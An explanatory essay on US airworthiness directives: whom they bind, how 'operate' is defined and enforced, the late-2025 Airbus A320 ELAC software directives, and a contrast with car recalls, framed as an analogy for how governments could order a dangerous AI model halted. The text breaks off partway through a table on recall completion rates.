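# Whom Airworthiness Directives Bind, How Operators Are Made to Comply, and What This Means for Halting AI

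## What is an airworthiness directive, and who takes part in carrying one out?

An airworthiness directive (AD) is a legally binding rule about a defect in aircraft that are already in service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation safety in the United States, issues ADs for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances (installed equipment such as a flight-control computer). Each AD lists the models it covers, describes what makes them unsafe, and sets a deadline for the required inspections or repairs. An aircraft may not fly after the deadline unless the work has been done. The company that designed the aircraft normally devises the repair, but the AD binds the operator. A government that wanted to halt a dangerous AI model would have a similar choice of whom to order, since one organization trains the model, others run it on their computers, and many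 more use it.

Airworthiness directives are governed by part 39 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 39.5, as currently given in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues an AD when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that others built to the same type design probably have the same problem or will develop it. For example, a bracket that cracks because its shape is wrong gives the FAA grounds for an AD because it will crack on other aircraft too, whereas one that cracks because somebody dropped a toolbox on it is a problem only for that aircraft's owner.

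### One design, many hands

Regulators approve an aircraft's design, called the "type design", by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer may then build thousands of individual aircraft from that design. The certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and any other conditions that the regulations prescribe (*14 C.F.R. § 21.41*). The company that holds the certificate, or another design approval such as one for a modification, is the design approval holder. It keeps the drawings and the engineering knowledge, but it no longer has the aircraft after delivery.

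So a design defect creates one engineering problem and many maintenance jobs, and different people handle each. The FAA's web page *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* divides responsibilities among the certificate holder, the owner or operator, and the regulator. eCFR's *Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* limits who may work on an aircraft and who may approve it to fly again.

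| Party | Who it is | Its part in an AD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design approval holder | The company with the type certificate or another design approval, usually the manufacturer | Reports defects to the regulator and develops the design change that corrects them |
| FAA | The US regulator | Decides whether the condition is unsafe, issues the AD, approves alternative fixes |
| Owner | The person or company with title to the aircraft | Answers, with the operator, for keeping the aircraft in compliance |
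| Lessor | An owner that rents the aircraft out, often to an airline | May receive an AD on which the lessee has to act |
| Operator | Whoever uses the aircraft, or causes or authorizes its use | Gets the work done in time, or keeps the aircraft on the ground |
| Mechanic | An individual with an FAA mechanic certificate | Does the work and may sign the aircraft back into service |
| Repair station | A maintenance business with its own FAA certificate | Does and approves work for owners and operators that hire it |
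| Pilot | The person at the controls | Operates the aircraft in the plainest sense; may do minor upkeep on a private aircraft, but not on an airliner |

One company often fills several roles. An airline may maintain its own aircraft and approve their return to service. A manufacturer may alter aircraft it built, though it must use FAA-approved technical data for anything beyond minor alterations. An airline may also own only some of the aircraft it flies. Delta Air Lines leases 50 of the 127 Airbus A321-200s it flies, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

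The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board evaluates possible unsafe conditions in American products, and the division that oversees the product then starts the AD. For foreign products, the FAA usually follows a safety determination by the foreign authority that oversees the design.

### Why a service bulletin does not bind

Manufacturers send customers instructions for inspections, fixes and improvements on their own initiative, usually in a service bulletin. In *Service Bulletins and the Aircraft Owner* (2023), the FAA urges owners never to ignore a bulletin that concerns safety, and describes a Cessna T337 with faulty fuel gauges that ran out of fuel in July 2017 and crashed in a wood. The manufacturer had published a bulletin, marked mandatory, that called for regular checks of the gauges, but the maintenance logbooks held no evidence that anyone had done them. Even so, for private flying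 the FAA treats a bulletin as advice unless an AD includes it.

Labeling a service bulletin "mandatory" does not by itself oblige an aircraft's owner to follow it. In 2015 the owner of a small Eclipse jet asked the FAA about five bulletins that the manufacturer had marked "mandatory" or "required." The agency's Miami office had listed them as outstanding when the owner sought a permit to fly the jet from the Dominican Republic to the United States. One called for new fire-extinguisher parts by the end of 2012, when the old canisters had used only about 40 percent of their approved life. The FAA's lawyers answered that calling a bulletin mandatory, "without more, does not make it so" (FAA, 2015).

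If bulletins bound owners directly, manufacturers would be making law. Rebecca MacPherson, then a senior FAA lawyer, explained in a letter about an engine maker's inspection bulletin that the agency has no authority to hand its rulemaking power to manufacturers. She added that the Administrative Procedure Act requires public notice and comment for such rules, a procedure that does not apply to private companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and also rules on appeals in FAA enforcement cases, seemed to accept in a case against a mechanic that manufacturers could make bulletins compulsory. The pilots' and owners' association AOPA objected that this was not the FAA's reading, and that bulletins usually outnumber ADs.

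Airlines can be an exception, because an FAA-approved maintenance program may legally require an airline to follow bulletins that the manufacturer issues later. Otherwise, a bulletin usually becomes binding when an AD incorporates it by reference. Under section 39.27, the manufacturer's document then becomes part of the AD, and if the two conflict, the operator must follow the AD.

### What an AD can order, and how fast

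Section 39.11 allows an AD to specify inspections, conditions and limitations on use, and any other action the operator must take to resolve the unsafe condition. An AD can therefore let the aircraft keep flying under a restriction, or require inspections of a part at a set interval of hours for as long as the aircraft is in service, without ordering a repair.

Deadlines, which the FAA calls compliance times, follow whatever drives the danger. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2012), an advisory circular for owners and operators, gives typical wordings:

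- "prior to further flight," for the most urgent defects;
- within the next 50 hours of time in service;
- within the next 10 landings, or a number of engine cycles (a cycle normally runs from engine start through flight to shutdown);
- by a calendar date, where the defect develops with age.

The circular also explains that an AD's compliance time may end before the next annual inspection, although some owners believe they can wait until then. An AD still applies to an aircraft that has been altered. If an earlier modification interferes with the required work, the operator has to ask for an alternative method of compliance (AMOC), a different fix or deadline that the FAA accepts as safe enough. Anyone may propose an AMOC, but the responsible FAA manager must approve it before it can be used.

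The FAA issues ADs in three ways, described on its page *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. In the standard process, it publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, considers the comments and then publishes a final rule. If the work must be done in less than 60 days, too soon for that process, it adopts the final rule at once and invites comments afterward. When owners must act immediately, it issues an emergency AD. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that an emergency AD goes directly to known owners and operators and binds those who receive it, and that the FAA then publishes it for everyone else.

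### The A320 directives of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet over the Gulf, in clear weather and smooth air. The nose of the Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa. Those details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

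JetBlue acted first. Its technical staff used the flight data to trace the problem to one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The airline replaced the unit, tested the system, and described the fault in a service difficulty report to the FAA. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes that report. The repair dealt with only one aircraft, and it was up to Airbus, as the design approval holder, to determine whether others had the same weakness.

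On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced in a public statement that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that a significant number of aircraft in service could be susceptible. It sent airlines the engineering detail in an alert, which is similar to a service bulletin but more urgent. The alert, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), traced the vulnerability to the "ELAC B" computer running software standard L104. Earlier software on the same computer did not have this vulnerability. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later said that a software update had introduced the susceptibility.

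The remedy was therefore to return to the previous standard, L103+. If the computers and the aircraft both supported data loading, a mechanic opened a circuit breaker, uploaded the old software to one computer, checked the part number, and did the same on the other. If not, both computers had to be replaced. Airbus estimated the work at three hours of labor, told operators to do it before the next flight, and asked them to report back within a week of finishing. It also warned them that EASA would soon issue an emergency directive, which might ground aircraft that had not had the work.

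EASA, the authority responsible for the A320's design, issued its directive the same day. *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (EASA, 2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on November 29. Airbus's alert is time-stamped 17:11 in France on November 28, so an airline that read it at once had a little under 32 hours. After that, an aircraft with the affected computers in one of the listed configurations (EASA called these Group 1) could not fly again until L103+ was installed. The one exception allowed up to three flights to reach a place where mechanics could install it, without passengers and not on the long overwater or remote routes that need special approval. The directive also barred operators from putting L104 back afterward and from converting any other aircraft of the family into a Group 1 aircraft.

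An EASA directive does not govern American operators, so the FAA sent its own emergency AD, number 2025-24-51, to all known US owners and operators, also on November 28. It published the AD in the Federal Register on January 5, 2026. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) mostly adopts EASA's text by reference and lists exceptions. It leaves out the A320-215, which the FAA never certificated, and takes its list of affected configurations from a revised version of the Airbus alert. It also requires special flight permits for the repositioning flights, which EASA allowed outright, but keeps the same limits on passengers, routes and number of flights.

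The FAA counted 2,007 US-registered aircraft covered by the AD, but only about 550 were in Group 1 and might need work. For the others, the directive was in effect a ban on installing the wrong computer. Labor cost $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for all 550, and the cost of parts was unknown.

The US deadline is slightly less clear than the European one. The published AD demands the work "before further flight" and makes itself effective for each owner or operator on the date of receipt. FLYING reported that US airlines had until 12:01 a.m. on Sunday, November 30, which is close to EASA's time. Either way the airlines had no more than a weekend, and most of the large American ones managed it:

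| Airline | Aircraft affected | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 209 (first estimate 340) | Finished by Saturday morning |
| JetBlue | 150 | 50 still grounded on Sunday afternoon |
| Frontier | 144 | Finished over the weekend, no cancellations |
| Delta | about 50 | Reported full compliance by Monday |
| United | 6 | Expected minor disruption to a few flights |

These add up to about 560, close to the FAA's estimate of 550. Airbus (2025) reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft worldwide still needed modification. All these completion figures come from the airlines and the manufacturer, and neither regulator's directive includes its own count. They are still hard to dismiss, because an airline that overstated its progress would have been flying aircraft in violation of the order.

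The work went quickly in large part because the fix used older software that already existed, and on many aircraft the change could be made between flights. ch-aviation understood that older aircraft needed new hardware instead, which takes longer when spare computers are scarce. Some foreign airlines were disrupted more than American ones. Colombia's Avianca, for example, suspended reservations through December 8, Air Data News reported.

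EASA and the FAA issued their orders before anyone had established the cause of the JetBlue incident. Both relied on a preliminary Airbus assessment that named the computer as a possible contributing factor. Two months later, the NTSB was still investigating and using the same cautious wording. A regulator must find an unsafe condition in the design to issue an AD, but it doesn't have to wait for a finished accident report.

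Airbus issued ordinary service bulletins for the replacement on December 17, and EASA put a revised directive out for comment in April 2026. The result, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), superseded the emergency directive in July. It keeps the original requirements, accepts the December bulletins as another way to meet them, and lets operators install later computers that Airbus has cleared, so they no longer have to stay with L103+. It also gives operators seven days to amend the flight manuals of the Group 1 aircraft.

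## What exactly does the rule forbid, and who counts as operating an aircraft?

If an American airline had flown one of the Group 1 A320s on the L104 software in December 2025, the FAA would probably have charged it under section 39.7 of part 39 rather than under the A320 directive itself. Section 39.7 currently covers anyone who "operates a product that does not meet the requirements" of an applicable AD. The violation is the flight, so an owner who misses a deadline but leaves the aircraft in a hangar has not broken section 39.7, however overdue the repair is, and can fly again once the work is done.

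Under section 39.9, each flight in an aircraft with an unmet AD is a separate violation. An airline that flies such an aircraft six times a day for a week commits 42 violations. Neither section 39.9 nor section 39.7 mentions what the operator knew or intended.

### Why the FAA dropped the heading "Who must comply"

The present wording dates from 2002, when the FAA rewrote part 39 in plain language. The FAA had proposed the heading "Who Must Comply With Airworthiness Directives?" for the basic prohibition. A commenter pointed out that the heading left out the consequences of non-compliance, which the section also covered. While considering this comment, the FAA noticed that the old rule, section 39.3, had never stated who must comply. It provided only that no person may operate a product except in accordance with the ADs that apply to it.

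The agency concluded that this described the legal effect of failing to comply. Other rules determine who must do the work, and the agency gave parts 65 (mechanics), 121 (airlines) and 145 (repair stations) as examples. It changed the heading to "What is the legal effect of failing to comply with an AD?"

The maintenance rules determine who may do the repair an AD requires, while section 39.7 determines who has broken the law if the aircraft flies without it. A private owner without a mechanic certificate usually can't do the repair personally, but still may not fly the aircraft until a mechanic has done it.

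The FAA writes ADs for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, but not for other parts on their own. It explained in 2002 that a defective part, such as a bracket, endangers nobody until it is installed, so the AD covers the products that have it installed.

The section number matters in enforcement. In a 2008 case against American Air Network, the FAA's lawyers alleged a violation of section 39.7 when they should have cited the former section 39.3. The FAA Administrator, who decides appeals in these cases, reversed the finding for that reason alone. The reversal did not change the penalty, because the same facts also violated section 91.7(a), which forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft that is not airworthy.

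### The definition of "operate"

Section 1.1 of the aviation regulations (eCFR) defines "operate" as to "use, cause to use or authorize to use aircraft" for air navigation, so piloting is only one way to operate an aircraft. The definition applies with or without the right of legal control, so someone who neither owns nor leases an aircraft can still operate it. A "person" can be a company, a government body, or a trustee or receiver acting for one.

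Congress defined operating an aircraft as broadly as the FAA did. USLegal's *Operate Aircrafts Law and Legal Definition* quotes section 40102 of title 49, which includes "causing or authorizing the operation of aircraft" in its definition.

Part 39 uses the broad word "operate," so several people can operate the same flight at the same time, and each can violate section 39.7. The regulations also define a narrower term, "operational control," as authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight. If Part 39 used that term instead, an AD would mostly bind whoever dispatches the aircraft.

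Parties can still dispute whether a particular company operated a flight. An administrative law judge held that AS LLC was not responsible for operating flights that broke rules on pilot training and other matters. The FAA reversed that decision on appeal, found sufficient evidence that the company had operated the flights, and imposed a $44,000 penalty. The case did not involve an AD, but liability in AD cases also depends on the meaning of "operate".

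Separately, eCFR's *§ 91.403 General* makes the owner or operator "primarily responsible" for keeping the aircraft airworthy, including compliance with part 39. The rule does not specify which of them comes first when they are different people. "Primarily" also leaves room for others to be responsible, including the pilot in command, who must determine whether the aircraft is in condition for safe flight. AviationPros' *Airworthiness in Operation* points out that this applies to every pilot in command, not just airline captains.

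### Emergency ADs and leased aircraft

Until the FAA publishes an emergency AD, the AD binds only people with "actual notice," meaning those who have received it. According to the FAA's 2012 circular, the agency sends emergency ADs by first-class mail or fax to the registered owners of the affected aircraft.

Weeks can pass before the published version of an emergency AD takes effect. In an example from the circular, the FAA issued emergency AD 2006-17-51 on August 15, 2006, effective on receipt. The published version took effect for everyone else on September 18, 34 days later. During that time, two operators with identical aircraft could have different legal duties because only one had received the emergency AD.

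The letter goes to the registered owner, which for a leased aircraft may be a bank or leasing company that never handles it. The airline that flies the aircraft may know nothing about the letter. The circular says that compliance can be a problem for operators of leased aircraft and that "safety may be jeopardized."

An airline that has not received the emergency AD is not yet bound by it. It might still violate section 91.7(a) by flying the aircraft, since an airworthy aircraft must also be in a condition for safe operation, whether or not an AD exists. The owner that reads the letter and does nothing is in a worse position, because it has notice and is arguably still authorizing the flights.

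According to the FAA's current website, emergency ADs go to known operators as well as owners. In the A320 case, Airbus had also warned the airlines.

### A bank, an airline, a repair station and a captain

Suppose a bank owns an airliner and leases it to an airline, which pays a repair station to maintain it. An ordinary published AD requires an inspection by Friday. Nobody does the inspection, and on Saturday a captain employed by the airline flies the airliner twice.

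| Party | Does it operate the aircraft? | Where it is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | Yes, it uses the aircraft and orders the flights | Section 39.7, twice; section 91.7(a), for operating an unairworthy aircraft; section 91.403(a), for upkeep |
| Captain | Yes, by piloting | Section 39.7, twice; section 91.7(a); section 91.7(b), the pilot's own duty to determine that the aircraft is safe to fly |
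| Bank | Arguably, because it authorized the airline to use the aircraft | Section 91.403(a), which mentions owners; section 39.7 if leasing counts as authorizing these flights |
| Repair station | No | Section 43.15(a), if it carried out an inspection that should have included the AD |

Neither the airline nor the captain can credibly deny operating the aircraft, though a captain who had no way of learning about the missed inspection might hope for leniency.

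The bank's position is less certain. The FAA's circular makes the registered owner or operator responsible for ADs on every aircraft "it owns or operates," and the definition of "operate" mentions owners. But a bank that signed a ten-year lease and has no say in the schedule has authorized Saturday's flights only in a very general way. The case against it would be much stronger if it had known about the missed deadline and let the flights continue.

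Whether the repair station broke a rule depends on what it did and when. Under section 43.15(a), anyone who performs a required inspection must determine that the aircraft meets all applicable airworthiness requirements, including ADs. If the station last inspected the airliner a month earlier, before the AD was due, it may have broken no rule. Airlines usually inspect their aircraft in portions under a continuous program. In that case, the inspector must check an AD only if the portion includes the area the AD covers, and the program may leave ADs out because the airline handles them separately.

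### "We paid someone to look after that"

The airline's most natural defense is that it hired professionals and relied on them. A flight school tried this defense in a case the FAA Administrator decided, *In the Matter of: Ace Pilot Training* (2005).

Ace had about eight aircraft and took them to a repair station, Piedmont Hawthorne, for maintenance. During a routine inspection, an FAA inspector found that Ace had flown three of them past AD deadlines. These were recurring ADs, which require the same work again after a certain number of hours.

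| Aircraft | Work required | Hours left at the last annual inspection before the deadline | Hours flown past the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mooney M20C | Lubricate flight controls and landing gear | 2.2 | 47.6 |
| Mooney M20C (same aircraft) | Test the ignition switch | 2.2 | 47.6 |
| Piper PA28-140 | Replace oil cooler hoses | 87.59 | 34.22 |
| Piper PA28-140 (a second one) | Replace oil cooler hoses | 45.86 | 34.57 |

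The administrative law judge accepted most of the defense. He found that the repair station had told Ace's owner about the Mooney's lubrication, which was due in 2.2 hours, and held Ace liable for that AD only. For the other ADs, he found no proof that Ace actually knew it was about to fly past the deadline. He thought a school could reasonably rely on a repair station that had returned its aircraft to service.

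Administrator Marion Blakey reversed this and found that Ace had committed every violation. She held that an operator has a responsibility, independent of the repair station's, to know when ADs are due and make sure someone completes them on time. She relied on the words "primarily responsible" in section 91.403(a) and on Ace's duty to keep records that show when recurring work is next due. A brief look at its records would have shown Ace that the Mooney had 2.2 hours left.

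The facts also weakened the defense. None of the ADs was due when the repair station signed the aircraft off at those annual inspections, so the aircraft were airworthy and the station had returned them to service correctly. Ace then kept flying them. Ace complained that the FAA had taken no action against the repair station, but Blakey answered that the agency decides whom to prosecute. She added that both the operator and the repair station may be liable in a given case.

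She also held that flying with an unmet AD normally violates the rule against careless or reckless operation, even without other evidence of carelessness. She imposed no separate penalty for that violation and set the total at $8,000.

Ace brought one of the Pipers in for an annual inspection 8.53 hours after the hose deadline, and the station noted that it had "checked" all ADs but recorded no work on them. Blakey did not decide whether Ace could reasonably rely on that note, because the violation had already happened. Her decision therefore leaves open the defense of an operator that delivers its aircraft on time and gets back a signed but false record of the AD work. That operator would have a much more sympathetic case, but section 39.7 contains no exception for it, so its good faith would probably affect the penalty or the FAA's decision whether to bring a case.

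The law firm Shackelford says that in civil lawsuits after accidents, courts in some states have let aircraft owners delegate maintenance to somebody else and so potentially avoid liability. Those rulings don't bind the FAA, and the firm advises that the defense will not help in an enforcement action.

### Two kinds of permission

An operator that cannot or does not want to do exactly what an AD requires needs the FAA's permission. Permission to use a different fix or deadline is called an alternative method of compliance (AMOC). The operator sends the request to its principal inspector, if it has one, who may add comments and then forwards it to the manager of the office named in the AD.

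When the FAA rewrote part 39, two commenters asked it to promise approval for any alternative at least as safe as the AD's method. The FAA declined to set specific standards, but its test is arguably more generous than the one they proposed. An alternative must provide "an acceptable level of safety," and the agency may approve one that is not technically equivalent to the original.

Small departures from an AD also violate the rule, according to FAA guidance that a rulemaking committee reproduced in AD ARC's *Summary Sheet* (2011). An airline may copy an AD's instructions onto its own job cards without an AMOC if the copy is exact. But if it substitutes a different fastener for the one the AD specifies, every flight violates section 39.7. Using a newer edition of the manufacturer's bulletin also requires an AMOC if its technical requirements differ from those of the edition in the AD.

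The other permission is a special flight permit, often called a ferry permit, which lets an operator fly a non-compliant aircraft to a place where mechanics can work on it. Some operators have standing authority for such flights in their operating approvals, and others apply to the local FAA office. The FAA can attach conditions to a permit or refuse it, and can rule out permits in the AD itself when even one flight would be too dangerous.

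The FAA's *In the Matter of: Ronald Haydon Whitley* (2009) shows how narrow a permit can be. Whitley owned a Cessna 185 floatplane with a corroded engine mount and a cracked exhaust. In October 2004 the FAA permitted one flight from Hagerstown, Maryland, to Warrenton, Virginia, for maintenance. He had to take the most direct route, carry only necessary crew, avoid congested areas, and have a mechanic inspect the aircraft first. The permit expired on arrival, or on October 11 at the latest.

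Whitley made that flight legally. The aircraft then stayed in Warrenton until about December 31, when he flew it to Fredericksburg, less than 23 nautical miles away, without another permit. The aircraft did not comply with three ADs. One required an annual check of the seat rails for cracks, and no check had been recorded since September 1999. The Administrator affirmed a $3,700 penalty for this and for the aircraft's other faults.

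Although Whitley was at the controls, the FAA pursued him as the owner and operator. That choice determined who heard the case, because an individual penalized for acting as a pilot appeals to the NTSB. The captain in the example above would appeal by a different route than the airline.

### Does the duty end once the repair is done?

Many ADs require a single modification and no further work. The word "comply" does not make clear whether the operator must then keep the aircraft in the modified state permanently.

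The question came up because an earlier review team had worried that a literal reading was too harsh. Its example was a duct clamp that had been installed as an AD required but had apparently rotated after many landings. If the aircraft must match the AD exactly on every flight, the operator was violating section 39.7 without having done anything. The team wanted the FAA to make clear that an AD requires the operator to take an action, and that comparing the aircraft with the AD's specifications doesn't necessarily settle whether the operator has complied.

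FAA staff objected that an operator could then install a modification, record it in the logbook, and immediately remove it without violating section 39.7. They also doubted that the clamp had moved by itself. They found no case in which the FAA had taken enforcement action over an aircraft drifting out of its required state, and wrote that if an operator wasn't responsible for the fault, the agency would at most take administrative action.

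The AD ARC working group, whose members came from the FAA and industry, then disagreed about the verb in section 39.9, which applies "if the requirements of an airworthiness directive have not been met." A minority read this as referring to a past event, so that once an operator has done the work on time, the requirements have been met and nothing that happens later can change that. Their paper cites four English-teaching websites on the present perfect tense and suggests that "never" could replace "not" without changing the meaning. They did not think this reading would make it legal to bring the defect back, because section 43.13(b), a general maintenance rule, would still forbid it.

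The FAA replied that section 39.9 only explains how to count violations. The prohibition is in section 39.7, which is written in the present tense and covers anyone who operates a product that "does not meet" the requirements. The FAA's reading seems to fit the text better. Under the minority's reading, an operator could change the modified part on its own judgment, and the FAA would have to prove that the change had made the aircraft unsafe again. Under the FAA's reading, the operator must get an AMOC first.

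The majority of the working group agreed with the FAA but asked for a formal legal opinion. The FAA (2011) published a draft, which also argued that section 39.7 would be pointless unless it required the operator to keep the result of the work, since an AD already requires the operator to do the work. The final version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (2016), confirmed that the duty continues after the repair. Operators may do standard maintenance on the modified aircraft without asking anyone, as long as it leaves the required modification unchanged. Any change to the modification needs an alternative method of compliance (AMOC).

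The FAA was even stricter about parts that have been removed. Sections 39.15 and 39.17 keep altered aircraft under the AD, and the FAA concluded that the operator must request an AMOC even when removing the part has made the required work impossible. For example, if an AD requires an inspection of a pump that the owner replaced with a different model years ago, the operator must still request an AMOC. Some commenters had thought that the AD could no longer apply in such a case.

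This is reasonable because the replacement pump may have the same defect. The FAA explained in its draft that it doesn't have the resources to find out how each aircraft has been modified. It therefore leaves operators, who know what they have changed, to show that their aircraft are safe.

The repair industry's trade association, ARSA, objected to the result as well as the grammar. Its *New AD Legal Interpretation Draws Ire from Maintenance Industry* compares an older aircraft modified under an AD with a new one built with the same improvement. Both have an approved design without the defect, but the older aircraft remains subject to part 39 indefinitely, while ordinary maintenance rules govern the new one. Ryan Poteet, ARSA's regulatory affairs manager, repeated the argument in AviationPros' *Regulatory Discord* (2016) and complained that the modified aircraft "will never be able to re-enter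 a traditional maintenance program."

That complaint is overstated, because standard maintenance needs no AMOC if it doesn't alter the modification. The comparison with new aircraft is harder to answer. The FAA responded that it issues an AD only after the ordinary rules have failed to prevent an unsafe condition, so going back to those rules alone could let the condition return. This argument is most convincing when ordinary maintenance caused the problem, as with some wiring defects, and weaker when the cause was a badly designed part that the operator has since thrown away.

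The agency acknowledged that requiring AMOCs for what would otherwise be normal maintenance could be a burden, and it may relax the requirement in individual ADs. It would not go further in a legal interpretation, which can explain a regulation's wording but not change it.

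## Why are those who fly the aircraft bound, and not the company that built it?

An operator can owe the FAA a permanent duty because of a mistake in drawings the operator has never seen. In its main explanations of part 39, from 2002, 2011 and 2016, the FAA answered narrower questions, such as why ADs cover aircraft that their owners have altered, instead of defending this arrangement directly. Some of those answers amount to reasons for binding operators. Other reasons are inferences from how the system works, and the FAA has not had to defend them against objections.

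| Reason for binding operators | Stated by the FAA or inferred? |
| --- | --- |
| The FAA cannot keep track of how each aircraft has changed since its sale | Stated in 2002 and 2011 |
| Some unsafe conditions come from maintenance and not from the design | Stated in 1965, repeated in 2011 |
| The aim is that aircraft are safe when they fly | Stated in 2011 and 2016 |
| Only the operator can keep a sold aircraft on the ground | Inferred |
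| Some manufacturers are abroad or no longer exist | Inferred |

### The reasons the FAA has given

In 2002, the FAA explained why operators must show that their altered aircraft are safe. A commenter had objected that the FAA should not ground an aircraft that an earlier modification had already made safe. The FAA replied that ADs had become so complex partly because it had tried to cover every variation. It writes them for the main configurations it has approved, and operators that have made further changes must make their aircraft airworthy and get the necessary approvals.

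Another commenter warned that if every AD automatically covers altered aircraft, FAA staff may put less effort into writing ADs that suit those aircraft, assuming the problem "can just be thrown to the owner/operator." The commenter added that some alterations are too complex for local inspectors and mechanics to judge reliably. The FAA answered that the requirement was not new and that it would approve any configuration an operator could show to be safe. That doesn't really address the concern about its staff's incentives.

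The alterations argument shows that a manufacturer could not be the only party with a duty, because it has no way of knowing what later owners installed on an aircraft. But the argument leaves open whether the manufacturer should have some duty to carry out repairs. A law could, for example, bind the manufacturer for aircraft still in their original state and the operator for all others. Somebody would then have to sort the fleet into those two groups, and the FAA says it lacks the resources for that.

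An older argument for binding operators is that maintenance as well as design can make an aircraft unsafe. Until July 1965, the FAA could issue an AD only if the unsafe condition was related to a design feature. Amendment 39-106 then extended ADs to any unsafe condition, "whether resulting from maintenance, design, defect, or otherwise." The FAA quoted this in 2011 and added that it does not use ADs as a substitute for enforcing the maintenance rules. For an AD to address a maintenance process, that process has to be directly related to the unsafe condition. If mechanics across many airlines follow a procedure that damages a cable, the manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, and an order to the manufacturer would not reach the people doing the damage.

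This can't be the original reason for binding operators, because ADs are older than the amendment. AD 52-02-02, from 1952, already applied to the Ercoupe, a small two-seat airplane. But the amendment does make it harder to imagine moving the whole duty to manufacturers now, since some ADs concern faults that manufacturers did not cause.

The FAA's statement of purpose is probably the best of the three reasons. In 2016 the FAA explained that ADs are meant to ensure that products are free of known unsafe conditions when operated, as well as to get particular work done. A manufacturer could meet a duty to design a repair and ship the parts while hundreds of unrepaired aircraft kept flying, whereas a ban on operating those aircraft applies directly to the flights.

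### Control, and manufacturers out of reach

After delivery, a manufacturer has no general right to enter a customer's hangar and no say in the flight schedule. It can warn the customer and supply the fix. Airbus had done both in the A320 case by the time the directives came out, so an order to Airbus alone would have added little.

The operator is the party best able to stop an aircraft's next flight, which is enough to justify binding it. Others can also keep an aircraft on the ground. A captain can refuse to fly, a lessor may have a contractual right to take the aircraft back, and the FAA can suspend its airworthiness certificate. But each of them either sees only some of the flights or has to go through a procedure first, while the operator decides about every flight and can cancel one without anyone's permission.

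The FAA has some power even over foreign manufacturers. Airbus, for example, is based in France but holds FAA approval for the aircraft it sells to American airlines. But the FAA cannot easily supervise work in Toulouse day by day, and suspending a design approval would be a drastic way to get one computer replaced. It can regulate an American operator directly, whatever the manufacturer's nationality.

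The argument is much stronger when the manufacturer has disappeared. ERCO, which designed and first built the Ercoupe, stopped making aircraft decades ago. When the FAA proposed a new AD for the type in April 2011, an order to ERCO would have reached nobody. The agency asked whoever did the inspection to report the findings to its Denver office and to Univair, a Colorado company that now supports the old design. Owners still needed technical instructions, because binding the operator settles who must keep the aircraft on the ground but does not produce a repair. The reporting form referred them to an Ercoupe service memorandum.

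### State of design and state of registry

Countries divide the work along similar lines. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, gives each aircraft the nationality of the country that registers it. That country, the state of registry, issues or validates the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The state of design is the country responsible for the organization that holds the design.

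Annex 8 to the convention, which covers airworthiness, connects the two in a few steps:

1. A country that registers its first aircraft of a type tells the state of design.
2. When the state of design finds that some action is necessary for safety, it sends this "mandatory continuing airworthiness information" to the countries that have the type on their registers.
3. Each state of registry either adopts the information directly or assesses it and takes appropriate action.
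4. Reports of faults go back to the organization responsible for the design, so that it can look for a pattern.

For the A320, EASA carries out the state of design's duties on behalf of the European countries involved. The FAA issued its own AD because the United States is the state of registry for JetBlue's aircraft.

The state of design has access to the engineers, and the state of registry has legal authority over the aircraft and whoever is responsible for it. If the duty fell only on manufacturers, most countries would have nobody to bind, because they do not design airliners, and they would depend on a foreign regulator for safety in their own skies. This is an inference from the treaty's structure, not a reason the FAA has given. Under the treaty system, a country is expected to respond to an unsafe design. But when the FAA rewrote part 39, it found that no international standards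 corresponded to those regulations, so it would be wrong to treat section 39.7 as a rule copied from Annex 8.

### Car recalls put the duty on the manufacturer

American law on defective cars instead binds the manufacturer. Sections 30118 to 30120 of title 49 require it to notify owners of a safety defect and to remedy the defect without charge, by repairing the car, replacing it or refunding the price. The free remedy does not cover cars first sold more than 15 years before the notice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls, can also decide that a defect exists even if the manufacturer has not.

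NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the recall procedure. The manufacturer files a defect report with the agency and must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days. If it has no remedy by then, it sends an interim warning and a second letter later. It then reports the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years, and annually for three more.

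Federal law does not require individual owners to get recalled cars repaired, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A private owner who ignores a recall letter can keep driving the car. Even NHTSA's "do not drive" warnings are only advice to consumers.

The law is stricter with businesses. Dealers may not sell or lease a new car with an open recall, and rental companies may not rent one out. The General Services Administration leases more than 227,000 vehicles to other federal agencies, and almost 12 percent of them are under recall at any time. Its officials told GAO that the agency using a vehicle is responsible for the repair because it has custody and operational control. Airlines are responsible for their aircraft on a similar principle.

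NHTSA calculates a completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles remedied by the number recalled, excluding those exported, scrapped or stolen. Vehicles found to need no repair count as remedied. Recent annual averages come from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), and rates for individual recalls come from its *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*.

| Recalls | Time of measurement | Share repaired |
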